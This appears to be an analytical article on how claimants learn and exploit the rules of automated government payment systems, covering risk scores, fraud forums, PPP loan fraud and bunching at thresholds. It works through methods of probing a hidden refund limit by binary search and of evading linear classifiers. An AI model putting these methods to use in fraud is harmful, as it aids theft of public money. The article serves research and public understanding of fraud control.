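# How claimants learn and exploit the decision rules of automated tax, benefit and procurement systems

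## Automated decisions on claims, and who makes the claims

Governments pay out much of their money in response to claims. A claimant is anyone who asks a public body for money or a contract: a taxpayer seeking a refund, a benefit applicant, a firm bidding for public work, or someone posing as one of these. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) spent £311.2 billion on benefits and pensions in 2025-26, according to the *Report on Accounts* (2026) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. Staff could not examine every claim closely at that volume, and agencies hand much of the work to software.

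The software applies a decision rule, which determines from what the claimant submits whether the agency pays, refuses, holds or investigates the claim. Officials can write the rule themselves, or a computer can fit it to past cases, which makes it a learned model. Either way, the rule's output depends only on the information it receives, much of which comes from claimants. Anyone who wants the money has a reason to find out which information the rule uses and to adjust the claim accordingly.

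### Rules, scores and document readers

The simplest systems apply fixed eligibility rules. Kela, Finland's benefits agency, automates a decision only where the law and clear facts it already holds settle the matter, and it uses no machine learning. For example, it automatically makes rate adjustments that follow directly from legislation and cancels certain benefits when a customer ignores a request for information. Each automated decision includes a notice that a machine made it and instructions for appeal. In February 2026 about 20 percent of Kela's decisions were automatic, according to Andrew's Selkouutiset Archive's *Clear News* (2026), a collection of Finnish news bulletins for language learners. A new system costing almost €600 million should raise that to about 80 percent, though Finnish law forbids full automation of discretionary benefits such as social assistance.

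*Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance* (Zajko, 2023) contrasts rule-based programs, which suit eligibility screening, with machine learning, which is better at finding patterns in data, including hidden signs of fraud. Benefit and tax agencies usually turn those patterns into a risk score, a number, often between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely a claim is to be wrong or fraudulent. DWP uses one for advances on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. New claimants can ask for part of their first payment early while they wait for it. DWP's official transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes the process. The model, which DWP trained on the outcomes of past advances, receives data from the claim in real time and estimates the probability that the request is fraudulent. Requests with a high score go to an employee, who looks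 at the available evidence and approves or declines them. DWP mixes some control-group requests into the same queue, and it does not tell the employee the score or that a model made the referral.

In 2024-25 the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random sample. This was measured using staff decisions, so the comparison's reliability depends on theirs. DWP told MPs in a letter that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, by identifying around 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. Those savings look modest beside advances of about £0.8 billion a year. When the National Audit Office published *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), this was still the only machine learning model DWP had deployed, with four more in development and testing.

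Other models read documents. Germany's federal employment agency, the Bundesagentur für Arbeit, also pays child benefit, and parents of students must send in a certificate of study to keep receiving it. Staff used to check more than 150,000 of these a year, according to the agency's *German Digital Day* (2024). *AI checks certificates of study*, by msg, the software firm that built the replacement, explains that the system first checks whether the upload is a certificate of study. It then determines whether the course is full-time or part-time and whether the certificate's dates match the benefit application. The agency's list of current systems (Bundesagentur für Arbeit, 2026) classes this as partial automation or decision support. Reading a certificate does not establish that it is genuine, which only the issuing institution can confirm for certain.

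### Paying first or checking first

An agency can run any of these systems before or after it pays. Under pay-first, it accepts the claimant's word and looks for mistakes later. Under check-first, it holds the money until it has verified the facts.

The cost argument favours checking claims before paying them, because recovering money is expensive, slow and often fails, according to the National Audit Office's *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025). Yet of the 14 public-sector tools the report used as case studies, 11 look for wrong payments that have already been made, two stop them beforehand and one does some of both. The case studies don't cover every tool, but most of the data-sharing agreements set up to tackle fraud under a 2017 British law were also meant to find wrong payments after they had been made.

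The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, acknowledges in *Nine Ways Congress Can Combat Fraud in the Federal Government* (2026) that letting applicants vouch for their own identity and eligibility got money to people quickly, because agencies spent no time verifying anything. It still wants Congress to end the practice, citing the losses during the pandemic. The Treasury's Do Not Pay service checks recipients against several databases before payment, but only 4 percent of federal programmes use it fully. Others cite a lack of resources or privacy concerns.

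Limited staffing has the same effect. DWP once required every Universal Credit claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance. It now argues, in a fairness assessment also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), that demanding proof of all circumstances from everyone would be inefficient and would add steps for every legitimate claimant. Staff still have to review what software flags, and the National Audit Office found that departments had not always provided enough people to do so. In the United States, extra checks would add to the work of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which took 16 days to process paper tax returns in 2025 against a goal of 13, according to GAO's *2025 Tax Filing* (2026).

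The information needed to check a claim is sometimes not available yet. The IRS's inspector general found that the agency lacks some of the information it needs to detect identity theft. Bloomberg Law's *IRS Prevents Loss of $7 Billion With Identity Theft Detection* (2026) reports a proposal to ask Congress for an earlier deadline for returns now due by March 31.

Checking claims before paying them also harms some claimants. The researcher Iris Lim argued in 2024 that the British welfare system stops payments on suspicion and has too few staff to correct mistakes, so people miss rent or go hungry while they wait weeks or months for a human review. DWP reported a much shorter delay for its advances model, a median of one extra day for flagged requests that staff later approved. The two accounts do not necessarily conflict, because Lim was writing about the benefit system as a whole and gave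 no measured delay for this model. DWP's median also excludes anyone whom staff wrongly refused, and it would be the same if a minority waited a long time.

Agencies use risk scores as a compromise, checking a few claims before payment and paying the rest quickly. They can also review claims already in payment. DWP's Targeted Case Review does this for Universal Credit and saved an estimated £581 million over three years. In 2024-25, reviewers found that 20 percent of the claims they examined were incorrect.

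### The people behind the claims

Most benefit money goes where it should. DWP overpaid an estimated 3.2 percent of benefit spending in 2025-26, or 6.0 percent excluding the state pension, where mistakes are rare. Most claimants are honest and make no errors, and any system has to work for them first.

DWP attributes £2.0 billion of overpayments to claimant error, meaning that claimants gave wrong or incomplete information, or didn't report a change of circumstances, without fraudulent intent. Claimants also missed out on an estimated £3.7 billion to which they could have been entitled because of their own mistakes. Officials' mistakes led to £1.1 billion of overpayments and £1.2 billion of underpayments. The National Audit Office has complained since 2018-19 that DWP counts some misreported income from other benefits as claimant error, although DWP's own records hold the correct figure.

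Opportunists are real people with genuine claims who misstate some of the facts. DWP estimates fraud at £6.8 billion. Typically, a self-employed person declares less income than they earned. A drop in fraud over earnings explains most of the recent fall in Universal Credit overpayments.

Many claimants pay someone else to prepare their claims. More than half of individual American taxpayers used a paid preparer in fiscal year 2024, according to TheTaxBook's *GAO Report on Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2026). Most of this is ordinary help with a difficult form, but GAO's *Tax Fraud Costs Up to $304 Billion Each Year* lists fraud by return preparers as one of the three broad kinds of tax fraud, alongside evasion and identity theft. A dishonest preparer can file a false return for a client who doesn't know what is in it. Preparers also see the outcomes of hundreds of claims, while a single taxpayer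 sees one a year.

Organised imposters need no entitlement, because they claim in the name of real people who did not make the claim, or of invented people. The best-known case is American unemployment insurance during the pandemic. GAO also cites an alleged ring that billed Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, for more than $2 billion since 2022, spreading many small charges over many victims to avoid notice.

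Intent separates fraud from error. British public bodies apply a civil test, described in the National Audit Office's *An Overview of the impact of fraud and error on public funds* (2024), under which a claim is fraudulent if, on the balance of probability, somebody meant it to be wrong in order to gain by it. A criminal prosecution needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. GAO defines fraud as obtaining something of value through willful misrepresentation, which includes reckless disregard of the truth as well as knowing lies.

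Gaming means changing the information a system uses in order to get a better decision, without becoming more entitled to it. It does not depend on falsehood. Suppose a benefit has a savings limit and the agency checks bank balances on the first of the month. A claimant who moves money out the day before and back on the second is gaming the rule, even if every figure on the form is true. Whether that is also fraud depends on what the law requires the claimant to disclose. Someone who works more hours to qualify for a tax credit is also responding to a rule, but legitimately, because the entitlement is real and the extra work is presumably what the legislature wanted. Error involves no attempt to influence the decision. Much fraud is gaming that includes a lie, but a charity that applies truthfully for a grant and later spends the money on something else has committed fraud without gaming the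 decision.

The definition of gaming also covers an entitled claimant who rewords a true answer because the first wording triggered a check. The state loses nothing by this, which is one reason to be wary of treating all gaming as misconduct.

### Two kinds of wrong decision

A false positive is an honest claim that the system stops or treats as fraudulent, and a false negative is a wrong or fraudulent claim that it pays. An agency that uses risk scores chooses the score above which it intervenes. A lower cut-off catches more fraud but also stops more honest claims.

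Fraudulent claims are usually a small minority, so even a model that seems accurate can flag more honest claims than fraudulent ones. In a hypothetical programme with a million claims, 1 percent of them fraudulent, a model that flags 80 percent of the fraudulent claims and 2 percent of the honest ones would flag 8,000 fraudulent claims and 19,800 honest ones. About seven in ten flagged claims would be honest, and the model would miss 2,000 fraudulent ones.

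The two mistakes also differ in how they come to light. People whose payment stops tend to notice, and some appeal, but nobody appeals against a payment they should not have had. The dependable way to count false negatives is to audit randomly chosen claims. DWP told MPs that it has no formal programme of such audits for advances and infers the level of fraud from its wider statistics, which is why its estimate for 2024-25 ranges from £0 to £60 million.

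### Estimates of the loss

The uncertainty is far larger for a whole government. GAO's *Fraud Risk Management* (2024) put annual US federal fraud losses at $233 billion to $521 billion, or 3 to 7 percent of average federal obligations in fiscal years 2018 to 2022. Fraud confirmed by a court or similar body totaled $4.4 billion to $7.3 billion a year in the same period. Even the low end of the estimate is more than thirty times the highest annual total for confirmed fraud.

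GAO filled that gap with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws values for the uncertain quantities and adds up the loss each time. GAO's range is the middle 90 percent of the results. For the simulation, GAO collected investigative data from the inspectors general of 12 agencies, which together account for about 90 percent of obligations, and sorted the data into adjudicated fraud, detected potential fraud and undetected potential fraud. The estimate for the undetected category rests on assumptions, and some of the underlying records are poor. For fiscal year 2021, the Pentagon's inspector general reported at least $1.1 billion of confirmed fraud to one body, while the Pentagon reported zero to another.

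The White House budget office called GAO's fraud estimate implausible. It argued that interest on the national debt and other large items carry little or no fraud risk, so the fraud rate in the rest of the budget would have to be unbelievably high to reach the top of the range. GAO replied that the budget office had no data to back those exclusions, that nobody should apply GAO's percentages to parts of the budget, and that the upper end reflects high-risk conditions such as pandemic spending. By that account, the lower end is the better guide to an ordinary year. The Center Square reports that the Trump administration, by contrast, now speaks of hundreds of billions of dollars lost annually.

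That estimate left out revenue. In September 2026 GAO's *Tax Fraud* separately estimated tax fraud at $116 billion to $304 billion a year, about 2 to 6 percent of the tax owed for 2022. The GovIntegrity blog post *GAO Just Nearly Doubled the Federal Fraud Bill* (2026) adds the two ranges to get $349 billion to $825 billion, but warns that the studies use different years, data and models. The combined range is also probably too wide, because adding the ends of the two ranges assumes that both estimates are off in the same direction.

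Britain's equivalent estimate is £55 billion to £81 billion for 2023-24, but it includes error as well as fraud, and tax as well as spending. Public bodies detected £12 billion of this and estimated another £41 billion. The remaining £3 billion to £28 billion comes from applying a rate of 0.5 to 5 percent to about £560 billion of spending and income in which nobody measures fraud and error. That step accounts for nearly all of the range's width. The benefit figures are more reliable because DWP tests samples of claims, and the benefits it sampled made up 91 percent of spending in 2025-26.

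### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

Measurement is harder when the people being measured adapt to it. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, remarked that statistical regularities in monetary data tended to break down once the authorities used them to control the economy. This became known as Goodhart's law. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

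The American economist Robert Lucas made a related argument in 1976. Economists were predicting the effects of new policies from relationships in data gathered under old ones. Lucas objected that those relationships depend on what people expect the government to do, so changing the policy changes them too. The standard example is the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. If a government tries to raise employment through higher inflation, workers and firms come to expect the inflation and build it into wages, and the extra jobs disappear.

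A risk score has both problems. Suppose fraudulent claims in past cases often named a recently opened bank account. A model fitted to those cases will treat new accounts as a sign of risk. Once such claims start to fail, the more persistent fraudsters switch to older accounts, and the feature stops identifying them. Honest people who have just opened an account still get flagged. False negatives rise while false positives stay the same, even though the model has not changed. DWP retrains its advances model when performance drops significantly, which is sensible, but the new training data come from claimants who have adapted to the old version.

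How quickly this happens, which neither Goodhart nor Lucas predicts, depends mostly on how hard it is for a claimant to change what the rule measures. A claimant can easily change a self-reported monthly income. Changing a salary that the employer reports separately is much harder, because the claimant needs the employer's help.

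## How claimants find out what a system checks

Claimants can adapt to a decision rule only if they have some idea of what it measures. They learn this from official documents, from decisions on earlier claims, from people who prepare claims for a living or work at the agency, and from guides that other claimants sell or give away.

### Published rules

Claimants can learn some of what a system checks from material that governments have to publish. Eligibility rules must be public so that people know whether they can claim, and the questions on a form show what the agency wants to know. Payment amounts are usually public too. One US relief grant in 2020 paid $1,000 per employee for up to ten employees, so applicants knew that claiming ten would bring the most money, and many inflated their headcount. Applicants can exploit published thresholds in the same way. In the Paycheck Protection Program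 (PPP), banks and online lenders made forgivable pandemic loans to small businesses. Some firms requested just under the amount that required extra documents, according to the University of Virginia's *Pandemic Relief Efforts Help Prove Need for Stricter Applications*.

Agencies disclose less about how they verify claims, but some checks are public. The American news organisation ProPublica listed those that applied to unemployment claims during the pandemic. Federal rules required states to compare applications with a national directory of new hires, employers' quarterly wage records and an immigration database. In May 2020 the Labor Department recommended more checks, including a data hub that helps flag foreign internet addresses and suspicious email domains.

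Anyone who relied on that list would have overestimated the obstacles. Databases froze or slowed severely as claims surged, and some states told the department's inspector general that their computers could not run the comparisons on so many claims. Official documents describe the checks an agency intends to make, so a claimant has to look at the agency's decisions to find out which checks it actually makes.

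### Learning from the system's answers

A claim that an agency pays at once has passed whatever checks applied, and one that it holds has probably failed a check. Someone who can submit several claims and vary them can work out part of the rule from the results.

Suppose a tax agency automatically pays refunds below a hidden limit and holds the rest, and that the limit lies somewhere between $0 and $10,000. An efficient search begins in the middle and halves the remaining range each time. If the limit is really $6,200, it goes like this:

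| Refund claimed | Result | The limit lies between |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | paid | $5,000 and $10,000 |
| $7,500 | held | $5,000 and $7,500 |
| $6,250 | held | $5,000 and $6,250 |
| $5,625 | paid | $5,625 and $6,250 |
| $5,937.50 | paid | $5,937.50 and $6,250 |
| $6,093.75 | paid | $6,093.75 and $6,250 |
| $6,171.88 | paid | $6,171.88 and $6,250 |

Each claim halves the remaining range, which starts at $10,000, so seven claims locate the limit to within about $78 and fourteen to within a dollar.

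An ordinary taxpayer can't do this, because at one return a year the search would take seven years, and the agency could change the limit in the meantime. Filing all the claims at once would take 127 evenly spaced claims to get the same precision, because there would be no earlier answers to guide the choice of amounts. The search suits someone who can file under many names. One seller on a dark web forum that ProPublica read asked $70 for a stolen identity profile, and at that price the identities for seven test claims would cost $490.

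Random holds make each result less reliable. If the agency also holds a random one in ten of the refunds below the limit, the five of the seven example claims that fall below it have a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) of all going through. A single random hold sends the search into the wrong half of the range, and later claims stay there. Repeating each held claim once prevents most of these errors. Chance alone would hold the same refund twice only 1 percent of the time, so the search succeeds about 95 percent of the time and needs two or three extra claims on average. A low rate of random holds therefore makes probing slower and requires more claims, but doesn't prevent it. A high rate delays many honest people. DWP sends its control-group requests to the same reviewers as high-scoring ones, which similarly makes it harder to tell why an advance was delayed.

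Working out a risk score takes more tries than finding a single limit because the score combines many features of a claim. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, worked out how many tries are needed for linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and flag the case if the total exceeds a cut-off. Their method starts with one flagged case and one passed case, and assumes the person probing can submit any others. It changes the flagged case one feature at a time to match the passed one until the answer flips, which identifies a feature that counts. It then moves to a case right beside the cut-off and varies each remaining feature, in growing steps until the answer flips and then by halving, as in the refund example. This gives the features' relative weights. The easiest way past the classifier is then to change only the feature that has the most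 effect relative to how hard it is to change.

Each numerical feature needs its own search, so the number of claims required grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. If every search took seven claims, searching all 20 features of a score would take about 140.

Features with only two values, such as whether a bank account is new, are harder because there is no range to halve. Whether the account is new might change the decision only when the other features already put the score near the cut-off. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a particular yes-or-no feature ever matters is NP-complete, meaning no known method is fast in every case. But a person probing the system doesn't need the whole rule. When all changes count equally, Lowd and Meek's algorithm finds a version of the claim that passes, with at most twice as many changes as necessary, in a manageable number of tries.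 *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends the approach to a wider family of rules without reconstructing the boundary between flagged and passed cases.

Some handwritten rules are easier to work out. If a rule flags a claim only when several yes-or-no conditions all hold, someone with one flagged claim can reverse each answer in turn and see which changes clear the flag. With twenty possible conditions, this takes twenty tries.

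These results favour the person probing. Lowd and Meek assume that this person knows which features the classifier uses and can set them freely, and they call some of their assumptions an idealisation. A claimant often doesn't know the features and can't easily alter what an employer reports. Their experiments also used spam filters, where sending another message costs almost nothing and carries little risk, whereas a false claim can lead to an investigation.

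### Preparers, agents and insiders

A paid preparer can learn about what a tax agency checks by noticing which clients' returns it holds, without filing test claims. Agents played a similar part in Economic Injury Disaster Loans, which the US Small Business Administration (SBA) paid directly to firms during the pandemic. The application asked who had helped the borrower and for what fee. In *Is Fraud Contagious?*, Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2024) obtained the answers for more than 450,000 loans. They treated a loan as suspicious if, for example, the business was unregistered or had reported a different headcount to the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP).

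Of the 712 agents with at least 25 loans, nearly a quarter had no suspicious loans, and 10.5 percent had a suspicious rate of 15 percent or more. In simulations that assigned suspicious loans to agents at random, only 1.4 percent of agents reached that rate. Agents whose suspicious rate on past loans was ten percentage points higher also tended to have a rate about five points higher on later loans, compared with an average of 5.5 percent.

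This evidence doesn't show whether agents taught their clients or dishonest clients sought out agents willing to help. An agent who knew an application was false also had good reason to leave blank the question about who helped with it, so the data may miss some of the worst agents.

Agency employees can know more about the screening criteria than any preparer, and if one leaks them, claimants don't need to probe the system. Agencies can reduce this danger by restricting what staff see. DWP presumably hides the risk score from its reviewers to keep their judgment independent, but this also gives them less to leak.

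### The trade in filing guides

People who have no clients and lack the patience to probe a system themselves can learn what it checks from others. In 2021 ProPublica reviewed messages in more than 25 chat forums, on apps such as Telegram, where participants traded advice on false unemployment claims, a fraud that cost the United States at least tens of billions of dollars. The reporter said in an interview with ProPublica that cybersecurity firms gave him the names of a few forums, which led him to many more, all open to anyone.

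Sellers called a method a "sauce" and offered separate ones for individual states. A state was "lit" while it was still paying false claims. Claimants who heard that a state was lit could skip much of the searching described in the refund example, because thousands of people could use what one person had learned from a successful claim.

The guides contained step-by-step directions and screenshots of the application. Some also claimed to describe the anti-fraud software. They advised against switching to another device or internet address partway through an application, and one New York guide asserted that a script on the form checked for pasted text. The writers may have tested these claims, copied them from one another, or guessed.

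One seller asked $200 in Bitcoin for a Michigan method. The administrator of another forum gave its 1,300 participants a free Pennsylvania guide and said it would bring in $700 a week. When a guide stopped working, sellers soon advertised a replacement. In late June 2021, one seller announced a new "wave" for California, with a video and a written walk-through. Soon after Maryland detected about half a million potentially fraudulent claims, participants in two forums devoted to the state discussed moving on to Pennsylvania.

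Buyers couldn't tell whether a guide still worked before they paid for it. One bundle still included a guide to PPP loans after that programme had closed. Forum users worried constantly about being cheated, and one forum ran an escrow service that held the buyer's money until the seller delivered. Within hours of ProPublica's questions, the California seller's profile was replaced by a warning that users had reported it as a scam.

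ProPublica did not test any of the guides, since doing so would have been illegal, and the states it asked would not say whether particular ones worked. Michigan's agency called the advertisements false. Sellers' screenshots of incoming payments are weak evidence because they are easy to fake. The forums show that a market existed and what people in it believed about the checks, but not how many successful claims came from a guide. Some fraudsters didn't need a guide, because once they had bought a stolen identity, they could file in every state where it might work and see which ones paid.

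### How fraud spread between connected places

Better evidence that people passed methods to one another comes from a paper on PPP loans, also by Griffin and colleagues, which the *Review of Financial Studies* has accepted for publication. They used public records of about 11.5 million loans and flagged suspicious ones by signs such as missing business registrations, several loans at one home address and implausibly high pay per employee. These signs point to fraud without proving it in any single case. The average rate of suspicious loans was 12.4 percent, but it was 31.7 percent in Cook County, which includes Chicago, and 6.1 percent in Los Angeles County.

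Griffin and colleagues used Facebook data on links between American ZIP codes to see whether fraud followed friendships. The strength of a connection is the number of friendships between two places divided by the product of their numbers of users, so that large places don't look well connected merely because they are large. For each ZIP code, they averaged the flagged loans per resident in all the others, giving more weight to those with stronger connections, and called the result social proximity to fraud. A second measure used physical distance instead of friendship.

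Within the same county, after adjusting for income, race, education and other characteristics, a ZIP code one standard deviation higher on social proximity had 1.07 standard deviations more flagged loans per resident. Physical proximity also predicted fraud when used alone, but it added no predictive power once social proximity was included.

Connected places might have had similar rates of suspicious lending from the start, so Griffin and colleagues compared ZIP codes with similar starting rates. They identified the tenth of ZIP codes with the most suspicious lending in the programme's first month, then matched ZIP codes strongly connected to those places with weakly connected ones that had nearly the same rate that month. By the end of the programme, the rate had reached 35 percent in the strongly connected group and was still below 20 percent in the other.

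A local cause, such as an advertising campaign that reaches neighbouring towns, could produce a similar pattern. To rule this out, the researchers used social proximity calculated only from places more than 500 miles away as an instrumental variable. This isolates the part of social proximity that a local cause is unlikely to affect. The estimated effect was about the same, or slightly larger.

That deals with local causes, but friends in distant cities may be connected because they have similar jobs or financial troubles, and those might lead both to fraud without either influencing the other. Griffin and colleagues tested this in several ways. Adjusting for demographic characteristics barely changed the estimate, from 1.11 to 1.07. A direct measure of demographic similarity predicted fraud when used alone, but not when social proximity was included. They calculated that unmeasured differences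 would need about three times the influence of the measured ones to erase the effect, even if the unmeasured differences explained all the remaining variation. Similarity alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, although no such calculation can rule out a trait that nobody measured.

Their data on individuals are more direct. They collected the membership of 136 public social media groups that discussed relief programmes and matched 17,615 members to PPP loans by name, using only names that fitted one borrower. A manual check of 200 matches found that at least 86 percent were correct. Members of groups with words such as "method" or "sauce" in their names had much higher rates of suspicious loans than members of groups that gave ordinary help with forms. The groups' influence may not explain all of this difference, because someone already planning a false application would naturally join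 a group that advertised methods.

The clusters of identical loans are the hardest evidence to explain by similarity between connected counties. In Illinois, one lender, Cross River Bank, made 4,299 first loans of exactly $20,000 to supposed insurance agencies, almost all with one employee. Another 938 went to supposed crop farms, concentrated in Cook County, and most of those reported exactly eight employees. Counties with stronger Facebook ties to Cook County had more Cross River loans with the same industry, amount and headcount. The share of loans matching the insurance pattern was 0.43 percentage points higher in the most connected fifth of counties than in the least connected fifth, against an average of 0.78 percent. All other lenders nationwide made only 392 loans matching that pattern.

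Two similar people who each decided to cheat would be unlikely to invent the same eight-person farm and take it to the same bank. Borrowers may have told others what to claim, or a few unnamed agents may have filed the same application for clients in several connected counties. The paper can't distinguish these explanations because the SBA has no records of who helped PPP borrowers. Either way, knowledge of what would pass spread through personal connections.

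### Thirteen years and thirteen months

In an older American example, manipulation spread much more slowly. The Earned Income Tax Credit, which supplements the earnings of low-paid workers, rises with income up to a point, stays level over a range and then shrinks. Chetty, Friedman and Saez (2013), in *Using Differences in Knowledge Across Neighborhoods*, found that in some neighbourhoods many more people reported an income that earned the largest credit, a pattern called bunching. This kind of manipulation rose from about 1 percent in 1996 to about 3 percent in 2009, according to a summary by Griffin and colleagues.

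In PPP, the suspicious share of online lenders' loans in the median county rose from 6.9 percent in April 2020 to 28.7 percent in May 2021. That increase took thirteen months, compared with thirteen years for the tax credit's. The two speeds can't be compared exactly, because the figures measure different things and PPP's last round brought in many first-time borrowers, but the gap is very large. Social media probably explains part of it, but tax filers also get only one answer a year, and the loans offered more money.

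People also use their knowledge of a rule honestly, as the tax credit shows. Chetty and colleagues studied parents' wages after the birth of a child, because a birth changes the credit they can get. On average, earnings in the range where the credit rises increased by 0.21 percent for each 1 percent increase in the reward for working. In neighbourhoods where people knew the credit well, the figure was 0.58 percent. Most of the larger refunds came from people earning more, which is hard to fake when employers report wages separately.

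The methods that spread through PPP networks may also outlast the programme. In 2022 and 2023, 9.6 percent of members of the relief groups with the most suspicious loans joined groups promoting dubious financial schemes, compared with 1.1 percent of members of the relief groups with the fewest. This might reflect lasting habits or the sort of people who joined the relief groups in the first place.

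### People who misread the rule

People who are given a rule may still not understand it. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, gave 100 Americans a complete and truthful account of a simple scoring rule and asked them to use it as well as they could. Participants advised a relative on how to divide ten hours between college application tasks, such as improving a résumé and writing a cover letter. A bar chart showed each task's weight. Extra hours on the same task eventually brought smaller gains, so the best plan depended on both the weights and the diminishing returns.

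When the features' weights were about equal, 35 of 52 people found an optimal way to split their hours, compared with 6 of 48 when the weights were unequal. With four features of unequal weight, only one person in 24 found an optimal split, and people spent an average of 4.1 hours too few on the most important feature. Eighteen spent time on the least important feature, where every hour was wasted.

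The study was a short online exercise with an invented applicant, a single attempt and no feedback. People with rent at stake might think harder, but a benefit system is also far more complicated than a bar chart with four bars. Honest claimants who work alone and apply once are in much the same position as the participants, while preparers and forum members can correct a misreading after the next decision.

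Misreading a rule can also hurt the organisation that uses it. In a mathematical model in the same paper, the organisation sometimes does better when applicants understand the rule perfectly, even though this makes them better at gaming it. This happens when misreading the rule would lead enough qualified people to stop just short of the cut-off, and unqualified people to make more effort than they otherwise would and pass.

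## Reporting what the rule rewards

Many claimants who adapt to a decision rule use their own names. They have a real household, job or firm, and change what the agency learns about it.

Suppose a housing benefit goes to households with a monthly income of $1,000 or less, and a couple earns $1,050, with $700 from one job and $350 from another. They can respond in four ways. They can misreport a feature, for example by leaving out $100 of cash earnings. They can change their real behaviour by working a few hours less. They can split the unit that the agency assesses by registering as two households, each well under the limit, which might bring them two benefits. Or, if the agency gets wages from employers but deducts childcare costs without checking them, they can shift the misreporting to childcare by reporting their wages correctly and exaggerating those costs.

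Working less is the only response that makes the claim true. It still has a drawback, because the benefit then pays the couple to earn less.

### Measuring a pile-up at a threshold

Agencies rarely catch enough individuals to measure these responses directly, so researchers look for bunching, an unusual pile-up of claims just on the favourable side of a threshold. They compare the number of claims near the threshold with the number they would expect if there were no threshold. They usually estimate the expected number by fitting a smooth curve to the claims further away on both sides and extending it through the range near the threshold.

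Take a hypothetical tax rebate for everyone who reports an annual income of up to $20,000:

| Reported income | Returns expected | Returns observed |
|---|---|---|
| $19,000 to $19,500 | 1,025 | 1,025 |
| $19,500 to $20,000 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| $20,000 to $20,500 | 975 | 600 |
| $20,500 to $21,000 | 950 | 725 |
| $21,000 to $21,500 | 925 | 925 |

The band just below the threshold holds 600 more returns than expected. The expected density there is 1,000 returns per $500 of income, or two per dollar. Dividing 600 by two gives bunching of $300, meaning that the extra returns equal the number people would normally file across a $300 range of incomes. Dividing by the density lets researchers compare thresholds in large and small populations.

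The two bands above the threshold are short by 375 and 225 returns, which together account for all 600. About 31 percent of the people expected to report between $20,000 and $21,000 reported a lower income instead, and some lowered it by more than $500.

If the researcher treats too few bands as affected by the threshold, the bunched returns pull the curve up and the estimate is too low. The researcher also has to allow for round numbers, since people tend to report $20,000 whether or not a rebate depends on it. Bunching alone can't show whether people earned less or only reported less, or who entered a false figure.

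### Misreporting a feature

In the 1990s Colombia introduced a poverty score to decide who could get subsidised health insurance. Interviewers went door to door, and a computer program turned each family's answers about housing, utilities, education and household members into a score from 0, the poorest, to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or less qualified. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million urban residents from 1994 to 2003.

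Sometime after July 1997, the central government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. Before then, the records had no consistent jump at 47. From 1998 many more families scored just below 47 than just above it, and the gap grew until 2003. Scores that Camacho and Conover calculated from ordinary household surveys, which did not affect anyone's benefits, followed a smooth curve.

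They then looked for the people responsible. Recalculating each score from the recorded answers usually gave the same number, so in most places someone had changed the answers rather than the score itself. They searched for families in the same municipality and month who matched on all four components of the score, and flagged the places where this happened most. That produced about 415,000 suspicious records, 97 percent of them below the cut-off, compared with about half of the respondents in a national survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. All of them scored 31 and had the same supervisor and data-entry clerk.

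No household could have arranged that, so the evidence points mainly to local officials. The jump at 47 was larger in municipalities where the previous mayoral election had been close, which fits the idea that mayors were buying votes with eligibility. Mayors could not serve consecutive terms, but they could help their party's next candidate. Some families also cheated, and there were stories of people hiding possessions before an interview. The search for repeated answers would miss these families and any official who varied the answers, so 415,000 is probably an undercount of the false records.

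Applicants for the American relief grant that paid $1,000 per employee, for up to ten employees, reported their own employee counts. *SBA's Emergency EIDL Grants to Sole Proprietors and Independent Contractors* (2021), a report by the Small Business Administration's inspector general, checked those counts against the employer identification numbers on the same form, which American employers must have. The report found that 542,897 sole proprietors and 161,197 independent contractors had claimed more than one employee without giving an identification number. If they had no employees, each was entitled to $1,000, and the agency overpaid them by about $4.5 billion.

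The number of grants to sole proprietors fell from 84,924 at $2,000 to 11,619 at $7,000, then rose to 20,350 at $9,000 and jumped to 300,751 at $10,000. The last figure overstates the bunching because it includes claims of more than ten employees as well as exactly ten. But more than half of these sole proprietors received the maximum by claiming at least ten employees, which is hard to believe of one-owner businesses without an employer number. The small rise at eight and nine employees is also odd. Some applicants may have thought that ten looked suspicious, but the data can't confirm this.

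Nobody checked what applicants reported before paying them. Forty-four applicants claimed to have a million employees, though they would have received the same amount by claiming ten.

The Small Business Administration disputed the conclusion that all these applicants had no staff. The online form had a single box labelled "EIN/SSN for Sole Proprietorship", so an employer could reasonably have entered a Social Security number. The form also didn't define an employee, and some people may have counted contractors or seasonal workers. SBA OIG accepted that the instructions were unclear, so the $4.5 billion isn't a measure of fraud. But confusion doesn't explain all of it, because it would have affected honest applicants everywhere, and Griffin and colleagues found that inflated headcounts were more common in ZIP codes with more suspicious PPP loans.

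The agency moved quickly because Congress wanted payment within three days, required it to accept applicants' own statements and barred it from asking for tax records. None of these rules prevented it from comparing two answers on the same form. The $20 billion fund ran out after 14 weeks, with more than six million eligible applicants still waiting.

### Changing real behaviour

A rule can also change how people live. England and Scotland once taxed houses by their windows, which were easy to count and a fair sign of wealth. Owners responded by boarding up windows. The Earned Income Tax Credit had a more welcome effect, since some American parents worked more to earn a larger credit.

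Poverty scores could have a similar effect on what poor families buy. If a family might lose its benefits for owning a television, livestock or a better toilet, the score is in effect a tax on those things. *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) tested this in a real census with the Indonesian government. Most families there work in farming or informal jobs and have no income records to check, so every three or four years officials interview about 25 million households and predict each one's income from its housing and possessions to decide who should receive aid.

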